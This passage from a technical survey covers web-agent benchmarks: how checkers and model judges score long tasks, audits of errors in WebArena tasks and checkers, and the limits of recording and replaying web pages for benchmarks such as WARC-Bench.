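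Even an environment that responded instantly would therefore cut the total time by only about a third. Replaying recorded pages would save less, because a browser still has to load each page and wait for it to settle. WEBSERV, for example, shows the agent the result only after the page has made no network requests for a set period, such as half a second. Over 30 actions, half-second waits add up to at least 15 seconds, longer than it took to start the shop in Docker.

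*WebForge* generates sites that need no server or database and run when someone opens an HTML file. Anything the agent changes, such as the contents of a cart, stays in the browser's storage. Hosting these sites is almost free, but running an agent on them can still be expensive. Claude 4.5 Sonnet processed 1.6 million input tokens for each of the hardest tasks.

Hosting is a larger share of the total cost when the model is cheap. At 2.4 cents per task, running the 789 working tasks in WebArena-Verified once would cost about $19, far less than paying an engineer to spend an afternoon repairing the map. The agents that Kerboua and colleagues tested cost much more to run, so for them, shorter tasks or a cheaper model would probably save more money than a cheaper website.

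## Checking whether a long task succeeded

Every run has to be checked, however much the website and the model cost. If the checker is wrong, the score is wrong, even if the builders wrote the task and reset the site carefully. Long tasks are harder to check because they have more requirements, and an agent can meet most of them and still fail.

### Four kinds of checker

The simplest checkers compare the agent's answer with a stored one. Miyai and colleagues took theirs from WebArena. An exact match accepts only the stored text, while a partial match accepts any answer that contains it. If the stored answer is "21", an exact match rejects "There were 21 orders", even though it is correct. A partial match accepts that sentence, but if a task asks for the best-rated product, it also accepts an answer that lists every product in the shop. Andreux and colleagues counted 176 partial-match tasks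 and 45 exact-match tasks in WebArena.

For tasks that change a website, such as posting to a forum in WebArena, the checker inspects the site itself. WebArena-Pro's checkers can also query the application's data, for example to see whether a booking exists. The agent's wording doesn't affect these checks, but they cover only what their authors thought of. A check for a new booking won't detect that the agent also cancelled an old one.

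A rubric splits success into separate criteria, which can concern the agent's actions or the outcome. The rubric for WebArena-Pro's client-meeting task has two criteria for actions (viewing the chat and typing the file's name, "Client Meeting Update") and two for outcomes (the file's existence and its contents).

A model judge is a language model that reads the instruction and a record of the run, then decides whether the agent succeeded. It can answer questions that are hard to express in code. In one WebArena-Pro task, for example, the agent must recommend a rock song that suits someone going through a breakup. Model judges also reduce the programming needed. In *AgentRewardBench*, which tests such judges on web agents' runs, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) point out that rule-based checks are hard to extend to new tasks and can miss successful runs.

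Many benchmarks combine these methods, using a rubric to list the criteria and then code or a model judge to check each one.

### What a single verdict hides

If a task has six requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task only 53% of the time. The pass rate can't show whether the agent usually misses one detail or usually makes no progress.

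Jang and colleagues score runs on the 200 Odysseys tasks against 1,225 criteria, an average of 6.1 per task. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the criteria along with the tasks, and an author checked every one. A judge model receives all the screenshots and actions from a run and decides whether the run met each criterion, one at a time.

Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion on 44.5% of tasks, but its average score per task was 68.9%. It fully completed only 11.0% of the 109 hard tasks. Even on the hard tasks it failed, it met nearly half the criteria on average.

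Criteria can still be too coarse. One task, planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, has a criterion that requires a game date for every stadium. An agent that found dates for 20 stadiums would get no more credit for it than one that found none. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often got stuck collecting schedules on tasks like this, and both scored zero on them.

Jang and colleagues also ran a judge that gives one verdict on the whole run, and it ranked the models differently than the rubrics did. The judge passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25.0% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 21.5%, while under the rubrics Sonnet completed 31.0% and GPT-5.4 completed 33.5%.

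To find out which method was more accurate, annotators marked each criterion for 120 of Opus 4.6's runs. The rubric-based verdict on the whole task matched the annotators' verdict 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the whole-run judge. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.849 for the rubrics and 0.508 for the whole-run judge. This comparison somewhat favours the rubrics, because the annotators worked from the same list of criteria as the rubric judge.

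### Criteria that depend on each other

A plain average treats the criteria as separate, but in a long task some depend on others. If an agent never creates a file, the file's contents can't be right. Kerboua and colleagues therefore arrange each WebArena-Pro rubric as a graph that records which criteria depend on which. When one fails, every criterion that depends on it fails too. The partial score for a task with *n* criteria is:

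S = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

Here *bᵢ* is 1 if criterion *i* passes and 0 if it fails. The task counts as a success only if S = 1.

Suppose, in the client-meeting task, the criterion about the file's contents depends on the file existing under the right name. An agent that reads the chat and writes the correct message in a file with the wrong name would then score 1/4. That is low for an agent that found the right information, but someone looking for "Client Meeting Update" wouldn't find the file.

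Partial scores show that many failed runs contain useful work. Of the 633 failed runs across the five coding-agent set-ups that Kerboua and colleagues tested, 375 earned some credit. Some of the failed runs nearly succeeded. For example, an agent using Kimi 3.1 Pro collected the details for a sales order and filled in the form, but ran out of steps before saving it.

WebArena-Pro has up to three ways to check each criterion. A deterministic grader queries the website's data or looks for required text in the answer. A heuristic grader looks for patterns in the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took. A model judge reads the run. If a criterion has one unambiguous result, such as an exact name, only the deterministic grader decides. Otherwise, the criterion passes as soon as any grader accepts it, and fails only if the model judge also rejects it. This protects agents that succeed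 in an unexpected way, but a wrong result can pass if any one grader mistakenly accepts it.

The model judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with human annotators on 89.5% of criteria across 300 runs. Agreement ranged from 83.1% to 96.9%, depending on which model produced the run. This variation could distort a comparison between two agents with similar scores.

### Mind2Web 2's judge scripts

Answers in *Mind2Web 2* can run to thousands of words, so each task has its own judge script, a Python program that calls a language model to make small decisions. The script uses an Extractor to pull names, prices and links out of the agent's answer, and a Verifier to check individual claims, often against a screenshot of the page the agent cited. It then combines the results in a tree. The trees average 50 nodes, and the largest has 603.

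One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is a "critical" node, so an answer that exceeds it scores zero. The five items are non-critical and each contribute a fifth of the score. Within an item such as the wardrobe, every requirement is critical, so one wrong feature loses the credit for the whole wardrobe. The general rule is:

score of a node = 0 if any critical child scores below 1; otherwise, the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none

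An answer with four suitable items scores 0.8 if it is within budget and 0 if it isn't. Some nodes also run in sequence. If a task asks for a paper and then its first author's email address, the script checks the address only if the agent found the right paper.

The scripts, which a language model drafted and people then corrected, appear to be accurate. A human evaluator repeated 720 of the scripts' checks, covering two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with 35 of the results. A developer of the scripts reviewed these disagreements and found that the human was wrong in 27 cases and the Verifier in seven, which gives the Verifier an accuracy of about 99%.

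That figure applies to single checks, and a long answer needs many. The seven errors came from 30 answers, so as many as seven answers (23%) could have contained a wrong check. The developer also reviewed only the disagreements, so the review would have missed any mistake that both the evaluator and the script made.

### How well judges assess long runs

Model judges do worse when they assess a long run as a whole. For AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues had annotators record pairs of similar desktop tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair. A recording that fulfilled its own instruction became an example of failure under the other. After review, this produced 523 valid and 850 invalid examples.

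In one recording, the person draws a pentagon in a logo, but the swapped instruction asks for a triangle. The later recolouring and exporting match the instruction, so the mistake is easy to miss. Given the recordings without instructions, Qwen 3.6 27B classified 98.9% of both the valid and the invalid examples as successful.

The table shows results on the 528 harder examples. A judge "with tools" could search the recording and open screenshots as needed, while one "without tools" received the whole run in a single request.

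| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Invalid runs rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |

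Tools made GPT-5.5 a better judge and Qwen a worse one. Judges with similar averages also made opposite kinds of mistake, so the choice of judge can greatly change an agent's score. At the error rates in the table, an agent that completes half its tasks would score 41% when judged by GPT-5.5 with tools and 66% when judged by Qwen without tools.

The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary benchmark. These examples are near misses that Lù and colleagues selected for difficulty, while many real failures are obvious, such as an agent repeating the same click until it runs out of steps. On the 683 easier examples, the set-ups in the table averaged between 84.4% and 96.0%. Newer models may also be better judges.

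Judges have also had trouble with ordinary web runs. In *AgentRewardBench*, which covers 1,302 of them, every judge had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than three in ten of the runs a judge accepted were failures.

Unwanted extra actions were the hardest mistakes for judges to identify. In one recording, someone completed the requested project work but posted the update to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. A database check that looked only for the requested update would also have missed the mistake.

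### Audits of hand-built tasks

WebArena's checkers are mostly code, but several research teams have found many errors in them and in the tasks themselves. Miyai and colleagues ran three agents on the 684 tasks that don't use the map, and reviewed the 229 that all three failed. They judged about 134 of these to be faulty. Of those, 75 had annotation errors, such as a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous instruction, and 59 had scoring errors.

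One instruction was to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer was that the site can't sort by rating and has too many products in that category. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating therefore failed.

About 20% of the tasks (134 of 684) are faulty, so Miyai and colleagues put the highest achievable score at around 80%. The faulty share could be higher, because they didn't review tasks that at least one agent had passed.

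Andreux and colleagues reviewed the task data while testing their own agent, Surfer 2, and corrected 71 of the 812 tasks. Some corrections only fixed typing errors, such as "canlled" for "cancelled". Others changed the expected answer, such as an order count from 24 to 21. Their agent scored 67.4% without the corrections and 69.6% with them. A team that corrects a test while using it to evaluate its own agent has an incentive to notice the errors that hurt that agent, so it helps that they published both scores.

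*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) looked beyond WebArena, auditing a sample of 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of the 23 cases, the checker had rejected an agent that succeeded, and in the other seven the task was broken. For example, one WebArena agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book.

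The type of checker seemed to affect the error rate. WebArena, which relies heavily on matching text, had five wrong verdicts in 23. WorkArena, which checks records in ServiceNow's software, had none in 24, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 12%. The overall error rate also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one of the AI models marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, the lowest share, and one of the human groups marked 20.2%, the highest.

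*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) is a more complete review of a smaller benchmark, which consists of 165 WebArena tasks. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on every task in four settings, then checked each failed run against the screenshots, the site's state and the final answer. In all four settings, the agent had a memory aid that kept notes on its progress, and in two it also had a written guide to the steps involved.

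| Setting | Step limit | Tasks passed, automatic checker | Tasks passed, after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory aid | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Memory aid and guide | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Memory aid and guide | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 recorded failures (10.0%) were actually successes. That is close to the 10.7% of failures that Dong and colleagues attributed to checkers. Common causes were strict answer formats and final checks that missed correct changes to a site.

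These errors affected comparisons as well as overall scores. The automatic checker counted 49 successes for the agent with only the memory aid, and 43 when that agent was given ten more steps. After human review, the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from the checker.

### Repairing WebArena

In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) kept WebArena's original websites but audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed checks that didn't match the goals. They replaced partial text matches with comparisons suited to the type of answer, so that a correct answer need not be marked wrong for its formatting alone. For tasks that change a site, the benchmark checks the site's underlying data.

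Agents also have to answer in a fixed structure. One repaired task asks for airports, and the instructions from ServiceNow specify separate fields for each airport's name, state and zip code. The checker can compare those fields directly instead of searching for the details in a paragraph. The answer also includes a status code, so an agent can report "NOT_FOUND_ERROR" when the requested information doesn't exist instead of having to guess that the expected answer is "N/A".

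The *WebArena-Verified* software scores a run from this answer and a recording of the browser's network traffic. It doesn't use a model judge, so the same run always gets the same verdict. This approach works for checking facts and database changes, but it wouldn't work for a task like recommending a song for a breakup. The repairs make new scores hard to compare with old WebArena results because both the instructions and the checks have changed.

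The project offers a hard subset of 258 tasks, which reduces the number of runs by 68%. Repairs are especially important for a subset like this, because a faulty task looks like a hard one. Of the 229 tasks that all three of Miyai and colleagues' agents failed, 58.5% were faulty, so a "hard WebArena" made from those tasks would have consisted mostly of faulty ones.

This can also happen when builders discard tasks that an agent solves, as Kerboua and colleagues did, unless someone checks the remaining tasks.

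### Why repairs become more important

Checker errors matter more as agents improve. Let *p* be the share of tasks an agent really completes, and *m* the share of those successes that the checker rejects. If the checker never accepts a failure, then:

reported success rate = p(1 − m)

share of recorded failures that are really successes = pm / (1 − p + pm)

In Gan and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5 actually completed about 36% of tasks, but the checker rejected about 20% of those successes. This lowered the agent's measured success rate by about 7 percentage points, and about one in ten recorded failures was actually a success. If the checker still rejected 20% of successes for an agent that completed 90% of tasks, the measured rate would be 18 points too low, and 64% of recorded failures would be successes. Researchers studying those failures to improve the agent would spend most of their time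 on the benchmark's errors.

Better agents may also reduce *m* by formatting their answers more reliably, but they may increase it if they more often find correct solutions that the task's author never considered.

An old review of a benchmark's checks can become inadequate when scores rise quickly, because a faulty check can wrongly reject more runs when more of them succeed. An earlier version of the WebArena-Pro paper from Kerboua and colleagues reported a best score of 37.0%. The November 2026 version reports 62.3%, partly because it tests different agents.

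Repairs therefore have to continue after release, and several teams can end up doing the same work. The teams of Miyai, Andreux, El hattami and Gan each reviewed parts of WebArena, and Gan's team still used the original checker in 2026, after the repaired suite had come out. Other benchmarks need similar work. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) uses an audit of WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, to document persistent problems in how researchers evaluate agents.

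### False successes

Most of these reviews couldn't find the opposite mistake, a failed run that the checker accepted. Miyai and colleagues started with tasks that every agent had failed. Dong and colleagues reviewed only runs that the checker had marked as failed, as did Gan and colleagues. The corrections from these three reviews could therefore only raise an agent's score.

Andreux and colleagues replaced WebArena's text matching with a majority vote among five model judges, partly to avoid counting wrong answers as successes when they happened to contain the right words. They didn't report how many such answers there were.

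In Gan and colleagues' best setting, the checker accepted 51 runs and human review added 12 more, for a total of 63. Nobody has published how many of the 51 accepted runs were really failures, but if ten were, the correct total would be 53, and most of the improvement from the review would disappear.

False successes do more damage when researchers use the checker to train agents, because the agents learn to repeat whatever the checker wrongly accepted. False successes also become easier to miss as agents improve, because reviewers who look only at failed runs see a smaller share of all runs.

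Checking accepted runs need not take long. Reviewers for Lù and colleagues spent 212.5 hours on the 850 invalid examples in AgentHorizon, or 15 minutes each. At that rate, checking the 51 accepted runs would take about 13 hours, less than half the time needed for the 114 rejected ones.

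## Recording real web pages and replaying them

A recorded page runs without an application or a database, because the agent's browser gets everything from a file that never changes. But it also has no server to store the agent's bookings, posts or orders.

### From a live page to a file and back

Recording a page starts with opening it in a browser, which requests the HTML and then the stylesheets, scripts and images that the HTML refers to. The scripts often request more, such as a list of products. Recording software saves each request and the server's response in a WARC file. Some responses arrive only after a visitor does something, so whoever makes the recording also has to open the menus and tabs that an agent might need.

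During a test, replay software takes the place of the internet. When the agent's browser requests an address, the software looks for it in the file and returns the saved response. The page's scripts then run again in the agent's browser, so the agent can click on things and see the page react.

Srivastava and colleagues wrote a replayer of this kind for WARC-Bench, using an automated version of the Chromium browser. Each run has its own copy of the recording, and resetting the site only requires reopening the page. When the team trained their own models, they ran 256 environments at once.

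Recording works best with a real browser, because simpler crawlers don't run a page's scripts. In April 2015, CNN began sending a front page whose scripts fetched most of the stories separately. The Internet Archive's standard crawler didn't make those requests, so the archive later filled the gaps with the nearest versions it had from other dates. In *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023) found almost 15,000 archived copies in which the stories and the page around them were captured more than two days apart, with a maximum gap of 90 days. Tasks built from public archives could contain similar mismatches, which recording a page in a single browser session mostly prevents.

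Replayers also differ in how they direct requests to the file. Public archives can't control their visitors' browsers, so they rewrite each page's code so that its addresses point to the archive. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages*, explain that this rewriting can break scripts that worked on the original page. Benchmark builders control the agent's browser, so they can intercept its requests instead and leave the code unchanged. *AgentHeal* (2026), which tests how agents cope when they can't access a page, replays its recorded responses under their original addresses.

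### What an agent can do on a recorded page

In one WARC-Bench task, the agent has to select March 21, 2025 as a departure date. The table shows where the recording would stop working if the page belonged to an airline and the agent then tried to book a flight.

| Action | What it needs | Result on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the calendar and picking a date | Scripts already in the page | Works |
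| Dragging a price slider or filling in a form | Scripts already in the page | Works |
| Opening a menu that loads its contents on demand | One server response | Works if someone opened the menu while recording |
| Searching for flights | A server response to that particular search | Works only if the recording contains the same search |
| Booking a seat | A server that stores the booking | Fails |

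Recording more of the site can solve the menu problem but generally not the search problem. Ten departure cities, ten destinations and 30 dates allow 3,000 different searches, each with its own results page. The builder can record the one search that the task requires, but an agent that searches for the wrong date will see an error. On the live site, it would see a plausible list of flights for the wrong day and would have to notice the mistake itself. An agent that takes a valid route nobody recorded sees the same error and may fail for that reason alone.

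Recording a booking wouldn't help much either. If the replayer matched requests only by their address, it would return the original confirmation page whatever the agent had entered in the form. A checker that searched for the words "booking confirmed" would then pass an agent that had booked the wrong flight. Zhu and colleagues also list logins, live chat and reCAPTCHA (a test for telling people from bots) among the functions that don't work on archived pages.

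Tasks that only involve reading are easier to support, even when they cover several pages. *AgentHeal*, for example, asks the agent for a final report, which a model judge and two fixed checks then score. It needs no database because the agent's work is in the report. A benchmark built on recordings can therefore include more than calendars and sliders, but it can't include most tasks whose result a server has to store.

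### Addresses that change on every visit

A replayer can return a saved response only if it can match the request to one it recorded. Many pages add a session ID, the current time or a random number to the addresses they request, so the addresses change on every visit. A blog post on web archiving, *Paper Summary* (2025), describes an advertisement that failed to replay because a script had put a new random value in its address. The post suggests fuzzy matching, in which the replayer accepts a saved address that is close enough to the requested one.

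Working out which parts of an address to ignore can take time on every new site. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann et al., 2026) automates this work to create training environments for web agents. An AI agent first carries out a task on the live site while the system records the traffic. The system then replays the session and lists the requests that have no match in the recording. It compares these with the recorded requests to find the parts that changed, and writes rules for that site to ignore them. It also makes up harmless responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as visitor statistics. Finally, the agent repeats the task offline, and the system keeps the recording only if the agent succeeds.

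Kar and colleagues kept 15,600 recorded environments and tasks this way, far more than anyone could practically prepare by hand. They drew on a pool of tasks from 146,000 websites but don't report how many of those tasks they tried to record, so the failure rate is unknown. The final step would also be a problem for a benchmark because it removes every task that the recording agent can't do, whereas WebArena-Pro's filter removes tasks that an agent solves.

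Ignoring too much of an address can also make the replay return the wrong page. If a rule discards the page number along with the session ID, an agent that asks for the second page of results could get the first page again. The replay would seem to work, since the browser would receive a valid response and show no error.

A replayed page can also malfunction if it depends on the current date. A calendar that blocks past dates would block March 2025 if the browser's clock was set to December 2026, unless the replay software set the clock back.

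Srivastava and colleagues say that sites that block robots or use Cloudflare, a common bot-filtering service, often can't be archived. They chose their 29 real sites partly because they could record them. WARC-Bench therefore leaves out many of the sites with the strongest defences against bots, which may also be among the hardest for agents to use.

### How faithfully pages replay

Zhu and colleagues recorded 100,000 pages from 20,000 websites, then replayed each copy three times without rewriting its code. Each time, they also tried up to 20 kinds of interaction, such as clicking a button or hovering over a menu. About 17,000 pages differed from the original in at least one attempt. The causes included missing responses, random behaviour and features that the replay software didn't support.

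They took 80,000 of the remaining pages and replayed them with pywb, the software web archives most commonly use, which rewrites the pages' code. This time, 15% of the pages lost content or stopped working properly. On one university's site, for example, the main menu no longer dropped down when the mouse hovered over it. After the researchers and pywb's developers fixed four common bugs, the share fell to 9%. ReplayWeb.page, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as similar to their own replayer, had problems on 10% of a separate sample of 2,000 pages.

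About 71 of every 100 pages passed both tests (0.83 × 0.85), or about 76 after the repairs. These are estimates, because 8% to 9% of the detection tool's flags in the pywb test were wrong. For benchmarks that don't rewrite pages, the 17% failure rate in the first test is more relevant.

*Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test on 8,150 popular sites. The researchers counted how often each page's scripts called certain browser functions, mainly those for styling the page and passing messages between its parts. For each function on each site, they compared the count from a live visit with the count from a replay of a WARC file. The counts matched in only 54% of cases, and in 42% the replay had fewer calls. On average, the counts differed by 13.3%.

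Many of these differences wouldn't matter to an agent. For example, one live page loaded a Google advertisement after a few seconds, while the replay showed only a static logo. An agent choosing a date could ignore either. But live advertisements and pop-ups can distract an agent or cover a button, so a replay that leaves them out may make the task easier.

Discarding recordings that don't work adds little to the cost. If 17% fail, builders need about 1.2 recordings for each one they keep. Finding the failures takes more effort. Among the faulty pages for which Zhu and colleagues located a cause, the browser reported no additional errors on about 30%. Comparing screenshots is also unreliable, because animations and rotating images made 69% of all pages look faulty. The safest check is for someone to complete each task on the replayed page. Otherwise, a menu that fails to open could make a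 task impossible, and the benchmark would count this as the agent's failure.

### Mind2Web and the next recorded step

Benchmark builders used saved pages before WARC-Bench. Kar and colleagues mention World of Bits, an early project that stored web traffic to make offline copies of sites but had simple tasks.

Mind2Web instead used saved pages to test one action at a time. For each task, it recorded the pages a person visited and the action they took on each one. The agent received one of these pages and predicted the next action, and its score depended on how often it matched the person. It then moved to the next saved page, whether or not its prediction had been right. Srivastava and colleagues compare WARC-Bench with a 1,013-task version of Mind2Web, which they note has no interactive environment.

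This method is cheap and easy to repeat because the page never has to respond to the agent. But it can mark good actions as wrong. Suppose the task is to buy green Levi's jeans for under $50, and the person who recorded it began by opening the women's clothing menu. An agent that began by typing "green Levi's jeans" into the search box would fail that step, even though many shoppers would search first too.

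Replaying saved pages can also hide serious mistakes. If an agent shopping for jeans clicks on a kitchen appliance, it loses credit for that step, but the next saved page shows jeans again. The agent never has to notice the mistake or recover from it, so a high score for individual steps doesn't show that it could finish the whole task.

WARC replay removes both problems as long as the agent stays within the recording. The agent sees the results of its own actions, and the checker evaluates only how the run ends.

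### How WARC-Bench works

WARC-Bench has 29 real sites, including GitHub, Zendesk, Google Earth and Kaiser Permanente, and 62 sites that a language model generated. Its 438 evaluation tasks are split into a development set for adjusting models and a test set for the final comparison. The development set has 60 tasks on real sites and 178 on generated ones, while all 200 test tasks use real sites. Another 1,059 generated tasks are for training.

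Each task uses one WARC file, a starting address, a goal and a checker. Srivastava and colleagues began with 15 common types of subtask, including form filling, menu navigation, table editing and data extraction. Each task must stay within the limit of 20 actions and have a single correct end state, such as "MacBook Pro" typed into cell A1 of a spreadsheet. Finding a suitable laptop would not qualify, because several answers could be right.

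WARC-Bench has four types of checker:

- A JavaScript checker inspects the page after the agent finishes. One checks whether a risk slider has the value 4.
- A URL matcher checks the address of the final page.
- A string matcher compares the agent's answer with stored text.
- A JSON matcher compares an answer made up of named fields, such as a total towing fee of 657.

None of these needs a model judge. But with no database to query, JavaScript checkers depend on details of the page's code. In the departure-date example, the checker reads a calendar property called "calendarfocusdate". Judging by its name, this is the date the calendar is focused on, which may sometimes differ from the date the form would submit. Someone has to test such details for each design, because another site's calendar may store the date differently.

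In the researchers' own set-up, the agent sees only screenshots, including those from its last few steps. It can take eight types of action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging.

### Scores on real and generated sites

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest test score, 64.8%, and GPT-5 scored 51.3%, both averaged over three runs. Newer results don't seem to be available, and Srivastava and colleagues still list 64.8% as the highest score on their project page. The agents that lead WebArena-Pro use much newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

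Some of the failures came from ordinary web forms. Claude Sonnet 4 typed a date in the wrong format in one task, and in another it added text to a field without deleting what was already there. Several models didn't close pop-ups that covered the page. OpenAI's computer-use agent often failed to put its answer inside the required tags, so some of its failures may reflect trouble with answer formats more than trouble using websites.

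Srivastava and colleagues observe that agents do worse on real tasks than on generated ones, and conclude that benchmarks need real sites. The table separates the two kinds of development task from the test tasks. The two "trained" models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL that the researchers trained.

| Model | Generated sites, development | Real sites, development | Real sites, test |
|---|---|---|---|
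| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| Trained 72B model | 87.6% | 78.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64.2% | 51.7% | 37.3% |
| Trained 7B model | 78.1% | 54.4% | 29.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same on real and generated development tasks. The gap was 2.6 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 60 real development tasks. Its score fell by 16.8 points, equivalent to ten of those 60 tasks, from the real development set to the real test set. Both sets use real sites and hand-written goals, so the test set must contain harder tasks.

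Claude, the strongest model, scored 19.4 points lower on the real test tasks than on the generated development tasks. Most of that drop remains when both sets of tasks are real, so the choice of tasks affected Claude's score more than whether the sites were real. Someone who made only the first comparison might have blamed the generated sites.

The results are different for weaker models. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 12.6 points lower on real development tasks than on generated ones, and lost another 14.3 points on the test set. The 7B model, which the researchers had trained on generated tasks, lost 23.7 points and then another 25.3. That training probably explains part of its first drop. The researchers hadn't trained the 72B model, so its first drop suggests that the generated tasks were easier for it.

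Tuning could also explain part of the second drop for the trained models, because Srivastava and colleagues used the development set, but not the test set, to study those models' errors and choose training settings. Tuning can't explain Claude's drop, since they didn't train Claude.

The generated tasks were still useful for training. In the final stage, the 72B model was trained only on the 1,059 generated tasks, and its score on the real test tasks rose from 48.3% to 52.3%.

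### What one more recording costs

Srivastava and colleagues claim that a new environment takes only a new recording, which is roughly true of the website itself. A recording of Zendesk or GitHub already has a realistic design and real content, so nobody has to fill it with data as WebArena's builders did. Later changes to the live site can't affect the recording.

But a recording doesn't include tasks, so the authors wrote all the goals and checkers for the real sites by hand. For the generated sites, a language model wrote the pages, goals and checkers, and people then checked that each task was possible and that the scoring was correct. The authors say this was "a lot faster" than doing everything by hand, but they don't report hours for either method.

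An example with made-up times shows why the missing hours matter. Suppose recording and testing a site takes one hour, and writing and checking a task takes half an hour. The 29 real sites would take 29 hours and their 260 tasks would take 130, for a total of 159 hours. Adding another 29 sites with the same number of tasks on each would take another 159 hours. Tasks would account for more than 80% of that time, so even if recording took no time, the work would shrink by less than a fifth.

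Half an hour per task is only a guess, but it is close to the 0.6 hours that Miyai and colleagues needed for WebChoreArena. They saved time by using templates, which WARC-Bench doesn't use. But their tasks were much longer, so WARC-Bench's tasks may have taken less time.

The variety that makes recordings attractive also makes it harder to reuse work, so each checker takes more work to write. WebArena's builders could learn how an application stored its data and use that knowledge for many tasks. In WARC-Bench, each real site has only a few tasks and may have a different calendar or table, and whoever writes the checker has to find out how it works.

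Recordings need less upkeep, but they still need some. Hantke and colleagues point out that an old recording can behave differently in a newer browser. Around 2015, for example, Chromium stopped loading insecure scripts on secure pages, so a page from 2010 that relied on them would no longer work as it did. Benchmark builders can avoid this by keeping the browser version with the recording.

Adding tasks still seems to be the slower part. In their ICLR presentation, Srivastava and colleagues described the 91 environments as "easily scalable to more", but they plan to ask the community to help collect both recordings and tasks.

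## Whether short tasks on archived pages predict success on long ones

Recorded pages suit subtasks better than most long tasks, because no server stores what the agent does. They could still replace some long-task testing if an agent's score on subtasks predicted how well it would complete whole errands. Srivastava and colleagues argue that WARC-Bench scores do track long-task ability, on three premises:

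1. Long web tasks consist of subtasks.
2. Agents that score higher on WARC-Bench also tend to score higher on WebArena.
3. Training a model on subtasks raises its WebArena score.

Long tasks contain subtasks. In their conference slides, Srivastava and colleagues split the task of creating a GitHub repository into setting its owner, entering its name, making it private, choosing no license and typing a description. An agent could do all five on a recorded page, but to finish the job it would also have to find the right form, keep track of what the user asked for and submit the result to GitHub's server. Using short tasks to predict success on long ones therefore requires evidence that agents that do well on the subtasks also tend to complete the whole task.

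### Six agents on four benchmarks

That evidence comes from running six models, all with the same agent software, on WARC-Bench and three other benchmarks. MiniWoB++ has simple artificial pages with basic controls. In ScreenSpot V2, the model must click on a described element in a still screenshot. The "trained" models are the versions of Qwen2.5-VL that the researchers trained on subtasks.

| Model | WARC-Bench (test) | WebArena (no map) | MiniWoB++ | ScreenSpot V2 |
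|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 38.0% | 71.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.3% | 34.1% | 52.3% | 26.4% |
| Trained 72B model | 52.3% | 26.8% | 59.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37.3% | 15.7% | 53.9% | 88.1% |
| Trained 7B model | 29.2% | 7.3% | 36.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Rank correlation with WebArena | 0.94 | | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The last row is calculated from the scores above it. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. With *n* models, and *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

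ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The six models rank in the same order on WARC-Bench and WebArena, except that GPT-5 and the trained 72B model swap second and third place. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

Srivastava and colleagues say that both ScreenSpot and simple widget tasks like those in MiniWoB++ "correlate poorly" with long-task performance. That is a fair description of ScreenSpot's correlation of 0.20, but not of MiniWoB++'s 0.83. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, WARC-Bench orders 14 the same way as WebArena, and MiniWoB++ orders 13. The WARC-Bench and MiniWoB++ rankings differ only in the order of GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and GPT-5 is only 1.6 points behind on MiniWoB++.

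Most of the disagreement in the table comes from GPT-5. Without it, WARC-Bench and MiniWoB++ both rank the remaining models in the same order as WebArena, and ScreenSpot's correlation with WebArena rises to 0.70. GPT-5 came last on ScreenSpot and second on WebArena, perhaps because an agent on a working website can see that a click has missed and try again.

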